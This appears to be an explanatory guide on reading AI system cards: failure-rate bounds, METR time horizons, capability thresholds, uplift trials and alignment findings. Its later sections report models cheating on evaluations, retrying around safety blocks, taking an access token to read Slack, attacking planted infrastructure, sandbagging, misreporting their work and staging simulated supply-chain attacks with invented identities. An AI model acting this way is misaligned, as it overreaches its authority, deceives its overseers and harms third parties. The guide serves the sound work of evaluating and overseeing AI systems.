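With no failures in 300 runs, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. For the simulation's severity-4 result, the upper bound is about 0.0055%, or one task in 18,000. In an outside test by Apollo Research, Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. If there are a few failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. The UK AI Security Institute saw 2 failures in 500 runs of one of its tests of Astra, a rate of 0.4% with an upper bound of about 1.3%.

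The upper bound of 0.015% applies only to situations like the ones in the test. In all 20,000 of Apollo's clean runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Without that explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of the same task, or 0.17%, which is 11 times the bound. Someone who quoted the 0.015% without mentioning the explanation in the prompt would badly understate the risk.

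Repeating the same few scenarios doesn't help much either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Thirty runs of each of ten scenarios are therefore closer to ten pieces of evidence than to 300.

In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length. With less varied tasks, testers could miss the kind that the model fails in real use. The tasks must also be almost free of faults, because if 2% of them are broken, even a perfect model will score only 98%. A hospital that checks 300 discharge letters from one ward and finds no serious errors can claim an error rate below 1% for that ward.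 It would have to check letters from the children's ward before claiming anything there, and it would need 3,000 letters with no serious errors to claim a rate below 0.1%.

### From rates to numbers of incidents

A small percentage is easier to judge as a number of incidents per year. Suppose a software firm expects its Codex agents to complete 200,000 turns a year on work similar to OpenAI's. At 34 serious flags per 54,218 turns, it should expect about 125 serious flags a year. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. The count of 34, plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, ranges from about 23 to 45, which is equivalent to about 85 to 165 flags a year for the firm.

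The monitor also gave Astra a minor flag (severity 1 or 2) in 13.62% of tasks, often for overstating its confidence or success. At the firm's volume, that is about 27,000 flags a year, or more than 100 per working day. Nobody will read them all, so the firm has to decide in advance which flags a person will review and how many of the rest to sample.

Multiplying a reported error rate by the reader's own volume of use is valid only if the test cases resemble the reader's own. For a company that makes 40,000 payments a year, Astra's 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions would give 1,720 a year. That figure is meaningless because OpenAI designed the test scenarios to provoke mistakes. The same problem applies to error rates on user-flagged conversations, and to any test in which the developer switched off safeguards that the customer will have.

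The units have to match too. Gray Swan's 8.5% covers 15 attempts per scenario, so the company can't multiply it by the number of emails it receives. Nor can it count every flag from a monitor as a loss, because some flags will be false alarms and some real incidents will cost nothing.

When no published rate fits, the company can measure its own. If the tool gets 3 payments wrong in a trial on 1,000 past orders, the best estimate for 40,000 payments a year is 120 mistakes. The extended rule of three gives 7.8 for 3 mistakes, so the upper bound is about 310 a year. Even if the trial found no mistakes, the upper bound would be 120 a year, so the company might still want a person to confirm large payments.

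Counts also show how much difference an improvement makes. In its launch summary, OpenAI says that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as Sol for serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't give the rates. That relative change is an absolute drop from about 13 flags per 10,000 tasks to 6. The software firm would avoid about 144 serious flags a year by switching from Sol to Astra, while a firm with 2,000 turns a year would avoid one or two. Minor flags fell by only 30%, from 19.46% to 13.62% of tasks, but that is 584 fewer per 10,000 tasks, about 80 times the reduction in serious flags.

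Relative changes look largest when the starting rate is low. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The first rate doubled and the second rose to 2.7 times its starting level, but the gains were almost equal, at 23 and 22 percentage points. A manager who has to deal with the failures may care more that agents still failed on 54% of the shorter tasks and 65% of the longer ones.

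### METR's time horizons

Some results are so uncertain that the interval is more useful than the headline number. METR's time horizons are the best-known example, and developers and journalists often cite them as a measure of how fast AI is improving.

A time horizon measures a model's ability by task length. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model has a horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

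It is easy to read too much into this measure. A 50% chance of success is far too low for payments, and METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. The test tasks are also self-contained and mostly involve code. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as when a purchasing tool clicks through a supplier's website.

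In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR says "at least" because it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, but the true value could also be lower, since the interval starts at 8.5 hours. A cautious reader could conclude that the model's horizon was probably longer than a working day and leave the upper end open.

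The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping: it repeatedly draws tasks at random from its set and redoes the estimate with each draw. When only a few long tasks separate the strongest models, the result depends heavily on which of them are drawn. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others, and bootstrapping doesn't correct for mistakes in those estimates.

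Intervals this wide make it hard to rank models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The whole interval for Mythos Preview lies inside that range. The models may still differ, because both faced largely the same tasks and METR says that comparisons are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. But METR also sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

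For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule affected the time horizon more than chance did. Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
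| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, and all three come from the same runs. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do, and puts the result far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

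The standard interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two values, because it accounts for the choice of tasks but not the choice of scoring rule. If a ministry reviewed its approvals whenever a model's horizon passed 40 hours, Sol would trigger a review under the other two scoring rules but not under METR's standard one. A ministry that wants such a trigger should therefore specify the scoring rule and what to do when the evaluator calls its own number unreliable. METR fell back on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

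METR has since changed the test. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Before comparing a horizon from the new tasks with an older model's horizon, a reader should check whether METR has recalculated the older one on the same tasks.

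## Reading findings on dangerous capabilities

A ministry sets a threshold when it decides to review its approvals once a model's time horizon passes 40 hours. Developers also set thresholds, for abilities that could help cause mass harm, mainly in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A company with a purchasing tool will notice findings about these abilities mostly through stricter filters and blocked requests. A university laboratory, an electricity company or a ministry may have to rely on the findings directly.

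### From test results to a threshold decision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause severe harm and how. (Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) It uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, then chooses automated tests that approximate that threshold. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the capability threshold.

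The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The framework calls for a judgement on all the evidence, so the scores alone don't settle the decision. A reader should therefore look for the indicative threshold as well as the score and, if the verdict differs from what they indicate, for the reason.

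Capability tests can measure something quite different from what a threshold describes. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had not. thezvi lists the five tests behind the decision: finding out why research experiments had failed, writing fast programs for an OpenAI chip, cutting the time needed to train a small language model, improving a trained model on a fixed budget, and building models for machine-learning competitions. But the threshold concerns how much the model helps every researcher at OpenAI, which none of these tests measures. thezvi thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with experience of using the model internally.

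Cyber tests can come closer to real misuse than biology tests, since a program can check whether an attack on a copy of real software works. Biology tests are the furthest from it because nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps someone make a weapon. Evaluators use harmless substitutes and written questions instead.

### What the labels mean

The OpenAI definitions below come from the April 2025 version of its framework, and OpenAI repeated its definition of Critical cyber capability in September 2026. Google's "critical capability levels" come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons, so the table gives its other thresholds separately.

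| Label | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 |
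| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Fully automates AI research: a superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
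| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known types of weapon | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Can substitute for scarce experts in making new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic, other thresholds | – | Conducts operations completely autonomously, developing new offensive methods and adapting to stay in place | Can replace Anthropic's researchers, or doubles the pace of progress for a sustained period |
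| Google, critical capability levels | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Speeds up AI progress substantially over historical rates, or automates the work of any Google team improving AI at similar cost |

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar in biology, as both concern helping people with basic training to make known weapons. But OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a model could reach High even if other AI models already offer the same help. The upper levels, Critical and CB-2, are less alike. An AI system that ran laboratory equipment by itself to make a known, regulated biological threat would reach Critical, but not necessarily CB-2, which concerns new weapons.

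The thresholds for AI research also differ. A developer whose pace of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's Critical level requires about five times the 2024 pace. A model rated "below Critical" at OpenAI could therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold.

The labels can mislead readers who compare models from different companies. According to thezvi, an independent capability index rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 about equally. OpenAI classes its model as Critical for cybersecurity, while thezvi reports that Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, to be below its upper cyber threshold. OpenAI's model may be better at cyberattacks, but the labels alone don't show that it is far more dangerous, because the difference could also come from the wording of the thresholds or from one company's more cautious reading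 of its tests.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model during development. Under the 2025 framework, the company also had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Astra card describes protections for internal use, including encrypted copies of the model and monitoring that can alert a person to stop the model's work. To check whether OpenAI followed its rule, a reader would need to ask for the Critical standard and the date the company adopted it.

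### Reached, ruled out or not ruled out

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI still tightened its controls and paused any work on Astra that did not meet them. In September, after more testing, it announced that Astra had reached the threshold. Because OpenAI tightened its controls before reaching that conclusion, readers can't infer from safeguards alone whether a developer has concluded that a model reached a threshold or only that it could not rule this out.

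A developer needs convincing successes to show that a model has reached a threshold. A model is unlikely to write a working attack on well-protected software by luck, so a few such successes can count for more than many failures. The reader should check whether the model had seen the answers in training, whether the targets resembled those in the threshold's definition, and how much a person helped. OpenAI's definition of Critical specifies "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a single success against a deliberately weakened target would not be enough.

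It is harder to establish that a model is below a threshold, because the developer has to show that low scores reflect inability. Suppose a model could answer 90% of the questions in a biology test but refuses 40% of them, and the grader marks refusals as wrong. Its score is 54%. If the indicative threshold is 70%, the model appears to be below it, although a version trained not to refuse would pass it. Weak tools, too little time or a single attempt can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI says it therefore tests with the highest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses on these tests.

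Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound in its framework, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A verdict of "ruled out" needs a margin for such improvements and an expiry date. A model may also hold back on purpose (sandbagging). Under the framework, evaluators either use methods that overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound. Since OpenAI found that Astra's monitors can miss sandbagging, a clean report from them isn't enough to rule anything out for a model of this kind.

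A developer needs much less evidence to say that it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, because it only has to show that its tests are inconclusive. OpenAI defended this approach in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), arguing that waiting for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable. But the safeguards also block some scientists' legitimate requests because of a danger nobody has demonstrated. When a developer says it can't rule out a threshold, the lead should spend less time on the capability scores and more on whether the safeguards work.

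### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Knowledge questions are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. They show that a model has information, but a person given that information may still fail for lack of practical skill, materials or patience. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, shifted its focus from whether a model knows biology to whether it expands people's ability to do harm. Knowledge tests are still useful for identifying weak models. If a model fails basic questions in a field despite thorough efforts to draw out its abilities, it probably can't guide anyone through the difficult parts.

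Expert judgement covers more than a multiple-choice test, since experts can assess a whole plan and notice errors the test would miss. It is also subjective, and experts disagree. In an exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to work on scientific problems with the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another.

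These figures suggest that the model saved a lot of time, but no similar group did the work without it, so the saving is an estimate by graders and participants. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 remains below CB-2. thezvi agrees but complains that Anthropic doesn't explain what higher number would have changed its conclusion.

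Task simulations are stronger evidence because the model has to do the work. On ExploitGym, a set of cyber tasks, Mythos 5.2 succeeded on 341 of 869, or 39%. Some of the tasks are impossible, so the 61% it failed doesn't measure how much it could still improve. Simulations also leave out much of the real setting, such as defenders who notice an intrusion and respond.

A controlled uplift trial is the strongest of the four for claims that a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group did better only because its members were more skilled. But a trial takes months and, unless it is large, may miss an effect that matters.

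### The trial by Hong and colleagues

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted five tasks that together represent a virology workflow. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the core of that workflow.

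Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The calculation used earlier for Astra's and Sol's flags gives a ratio of 0.79, with a wide interval, from about 0.2 to 2.9, because the counts are so small. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by four-fifths to AI nearly tripling it. About 14 people with AI would have had to succeed, against the 5 without it, before the difference looked unlikely to be chance.

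The separate tasks provide more information because more people completed them. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, and even this could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

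The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It doesn't show that the models gave no help, since an increase of 40%, or even a doubling, is consistent with the pooled data. A developer also can't use it to rule out that GPT-6.2 Astra or Mythos 5.2 has crossed a capability threshold, because these models are more capable and people now have more practice working with AI.

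The comparison group matters too, because Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's High threshold refers to the tools of 2021. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who are the concern in OpenAI's Critical threshold. However, the gap between high scores on written biology tests and modest results in the laboratory is still relevant to later models. A developer that infers practical help from written scores alone should explain why it believes the gap has closed.

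### STREAM as a checklist

STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in model documents. Its authors consulted experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Put as questions, its main requirements are:

- **Threat:** What ability does the test measure, and how is it connected to a threat? What score would indicate that the model has the ability or lacks it? Is there a sample question?
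- **Construction and grading:** How many questions are there, and how did the developer check the answers? If people or AI models graded the replies, how often did they agree?
- **Elicitation:** Which version of the model did the developer test, with which safeguards, tools and computing budget?
- **Performance:** What are the average score and its margin of error, and how many times did the developer run the test?
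- **Baseline:** How did people do on the same test, and who were they? If there is no human score, why not, and what comparison replaces it?
- **Interpretation:** What does the developer conclude, and what result would have changed its mind? What does it expect from its next models? Did reviewers have enough time before release, and did any of them disagree?

A lead can mark each item as present, partial or missing without understanding the biology. thezvi's complaint about CB-2 belongs under interpretation. Anthropic reports ratings and estimated working days, but he says a reader can't tell how far those results are from the threshold.

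Most of the questions also apply to tests of cyber and AI research capabilities. Like other measures of completeness, they don't show that a test was good, even if the report answers all of them.

### Outside evaluators of GPT-6.2 Astra

Evaluators can disagree about a model even when the reporting is good. On OpenAI's own biological tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the High level and made a small net gain at the Critical level, according to thezvi. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions, and two leading experts judged the model weak overall at coming up with threats. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists.

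thezvi's best explanation is that the model sensed it was being evaluated and held back. He points to possible signs of this in its answers to SecureBio and in some work for the UK AI Security Institute. That is one commentator's inference, and a duller explanation is available. Inventing a threat, answering technical questions and analysing data are different abilities, and a model can improve at one without the others. The evaluators may also have used different settings or versions.

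The lead should not average the four results, because a good score on a sound test is direct evidence of ability, while a poor score may have causes other than inability. Sequitur's finding should count for more than it would in a simple vote, provided that the test was new to the model and the earlier model had the same tools.

This affects how firmly anyone can rule out the Critical level in biology. It doesn't affect OpenAI's verdict that the model is High, since GPT-6 Astra's successor gets the safeguards for that level either way. OpenAI hasn't declared that the model has reached Critical, but it has begun to prepare for that level by developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. A university that wants access with fewer biology restrictions should record "High reached, Critical not firmly ruled out" and set an early review date. The purchasing company doesn't need to do anything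 about this.

On cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute compared GPT-6.2 Astra with other models and placed it at the frontier, while Irregular, a security company, compared it with GPT-6 Astra and found no improvement. Both findings can be right if GPT-6 Astra was already at the frontier. thezvi reads OpenAI's own tests as showing a moderate gain. None of these readings gives a customer a reason to relax its controls, because GPT-6 Astra was already at the Critical level.

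### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies when the company can "observe or expect" a sufficient acceleration. This wording became important in autumn 2026 because Anthropic and METR reached almost the same number, but readers drew different conclusions from it.

METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It compared how fast Anthropic's own capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

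The estimate has known weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate practical progress. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. The estimate also depends on which models are counted. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful to its conclusions, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

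A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's own estimate in the system card was 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 or more. But Anthropic wrote that it did not believe internal use of the model doubled its overall research progress. thezvi objects that the estimate can't rule out the threshold when about a third of the refits reach it, and he is right about the statistics.

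Anthropic's position is easier to defend if the threshold counts only acceleration that AI causes. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it stressed that this number was very uncertain. The pace had increased by 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than double. But at the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.6 times. The evidence therefore supports, at most, the claim that AI had probably not yet doubled the pace by itself.

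In an older argument, Anthropic also estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Individual gains speed up the whole company by less, because researchers also wait for experiments and computing power. If such waiting takes up half of a project, doing the rest instantly would only halve the total time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects Anthropic's estimate and argues that speeding up researchers' work about 40 times would far more than double progress. The two sides disagree about how much of the work AI can't speed up, which can't be determined from staff surveys.

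Surveys have other problems. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR (2026) also found, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. The amount of code written isn't a much better measure. In a July note, METR (2026) pointed out that AI may write more than twice as much code for the same function, and that it speeds up low-stakes code worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code.

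The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. According to thezvi, Anthropic states in the filing that it has met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had gone further and said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

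The ministry's claim sheet should therefore list the threshold as "reached, on expected progress", with the filing as its source. If the ministry had read only the system card, it would have listed the threshold as not reached. It should now ask Anthropic which safeguards the threshold triggers, when they take effect, and whether they cover Mythos 5.2 or only later models.

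## Reading findings on the model's own conduct

The purchasing company needs to know whether its tool will do what the staff asked and nothing more, though it can leave the weapons thresholds to others. Developers report this in the alignment section of a system card. In one simulated task in the Astra card, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra searched a running service's settings, found a secret access token and used it to read messages in Slack, a workplace chat program. OpenAI lists this among Astra's serious oversteps because nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted it to take the token.

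An alignment section is meant to show that a model stays within its authority, reports truthfully on its work, and doesn't sabotage the work people give it. These findings concern propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise.

### Why propensity is harder to test than ability

A tester measuring ability can give the model every possible help, and a few clear successes show that it has the ability. This approach does not work for propensity. If a tester tells a model to falsify data and it obeys, this shows that the model follows instructions, not that it would falsify data by itself. The tester has to create a situation in which misbehaviour would be useful, avoid hinting at it, and see what the model does. One extra sentence in the instructions can change the result. Serious misbehaviour may also be too rare to appear in a few hundred runs, and a model that notices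 it is being tested may behave better than usual.

Evidence of misconduct is also more conclusive than evidence of good conduct. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical reading of the card, compares the problem to judging a person. Catching someone stealing even one time largely settles whether they are honest, while evidence of honesty builds up slowly and never removes all doubt. A clean record is still some evidence of good conduct, and it is stronger evidence when the situations were varied and realistic.

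The table shows three of OpenAI's smaller conduct tests.

| Conduct | Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | After Auto-review blocks a command, does the model retry it or look for a way around the block? | 5% | 0% |
| Authority | Does the model follow a message board's instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information? | 52% | 0% |
| Truthfulness | Does the model make false claims about its own abilities and tools? | 12.2% | 4.2% |

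Almost all of Sol's failures in the Auto-review test were repeats of a similar command. Sol exploited a gap in the review system in only 0.3% of runs. OpenAI built this test and the test of barriers such as access-denied errors after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have practised on either. The improvements are therefore some evidence that Astra's training carries over to new situations, though it still tried to get around the barriers in 19% of runs. OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke misbehaviour. Astra used the board without being asked in 27% of samples but never followed the improper instructions.

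OpenAI also reports that Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra, and was ten times as likely to fail to admit that its search tool was unavailable. The lead should look up the rates behind these ratios. A purchasing tool that cannot open a supplier's price list and quotes a price anyway could do more damage than one that breaks a rule openly. OpenAI ran both tests without its standard instructions against such deception, so a vendor that writes its own instructions may get results closer to these than ChatGPT users do.

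### A planted target

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on the ExploitGym cyber tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI then built a test for similar behaviour. The test uses some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, in which the model must break into an authorised target and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves success. OpenAI planted a second flag in the infrastructure around the test, for example in an internal software registry with a security flaw. Reaching that flag took about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. A well-behaved model should not break into this infrastructure, however often it fails at its assigned task.

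At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards against cyberattacks.

On the launch page, OpenAI gives a different figure for Sol, writing that it went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time (48.2% in the results table). Two days earlier, OpenAI had written that Sol attempted to access the planted targets in 56% of tests. It does not explain the differences. The best clue is a note on the launch page that scores are "the maximum at any effort". If this means each model's best result, 48.2% could be Sol's rate at a reasoning setting where it attacked less often. The note can't mean the highest attack rate, because 55.4% is higher than 48.2%. The two statements may also measure different things,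 since a model can attempt an attack without getting beyond its authorised target. Or OpenAI may have rerun the test.

The lead should record the 55.4% with its conditions, note the other two figures beside it, and ask OpenAI which runs each covers. The discrepancy barely affects the comparison, because Astra's figure is zero in all three places.

The zero's value as evidence is harder to judge. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services during unusually difficult cyber tasks and reveals little about other work. OpenAI built no training environments to imitate the test, but it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training.

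*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the situation is contrived and easy to recognise as a test, and that Astra's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded in about half of the runs. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that misaligned models have until now misbehaved even where testers were certain to catch them, which gave people a warning. It argues that a sudden fall in misbehaviour to zero could mean the model has learned when it would be caught, and that a reduction of 50–75% would have been more reassuring.

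A well-behaved model and a badly behaved one that is cautious when it suspects a test would both score zero here, so the test cannot distinguish them. But recognising a test does not by itself produce good behaviour. By the sceptics' own figures, Sol reasoned about grading in about 98% of runs and still attacked in more than half of them. If recognising the test explains Astra's zero, Astra must respond to that recognition very differently from Sol.

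*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* also suggests that OpenAI removed particular bad habits without fixing their cause, because the biggest improvements came in tests that resemble the Hugging Face attack. It puts the improvement in simulated workplaces at only two- to threefold. That is right for runs in which the models had instructions on when to ask the user, where the overall rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 8.0% for Sol to 3.0% for Astra. Without those instructions, OpenAI reports a more than fivefold fall, from 18.8% to 3.4%. The rate in the Auto-review test, which is set in ordinary office work, also fell to zero. OpenAI may still have fixed only particular habits, but the pattern of improvements doesn't establish that.

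### UK AISI's simulated cyber tasks

The most worrying finding about Astra's conduct came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which reported on 28 September 2026 that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on.

UK AISI had seen something similar outside a simulation. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, quotes its technical paper on a cyber evaluation in July 2026. Across 122 attempts, the institute found 19 instances of AI agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. All 19 failed, and UK AISI knows of no real harm. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly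 told the agents how they could use the internet, and UK AISI thinks this may have contributed.

The new test recreates that kind of situation. The model faces a difficult cyber task on which earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Other AI models simulate all the tools, so the tested model can't reach any real system. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra acted out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made legitimate contributions first to win their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra acted out of scope in 2 of 500 runs.

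The reduction is about thirtyfold, although with only 2 cases in one group the true factor could plausibly be between 7 and over 100. Stating limits explicitly is therefore one of the easiest ways for customers to protect themselves. The purchasing company's instructions should name the suppliers the tool may contact and forbid it to open accounts elsewhere.

In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to provoke such behaviour, Astra considered scope in its reasoning every time. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), and in some of these cases it had identified them as automated in its reasoning. A company that relies on an agent to ask first should make sure that only a person can give approval, and that an out-of-office reply can't count as approval.

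An important weakness of this result is that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

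The finding is also relevant to the worry that Astra behaves well only because it knows when testers are watching. Astra suspected it was in a simulation and misbehaved anyway, where testers could see it. A model trying to hide its faults from evaluators would presumably have held back, although it would have had less reason to if it believed its actions were harmless.

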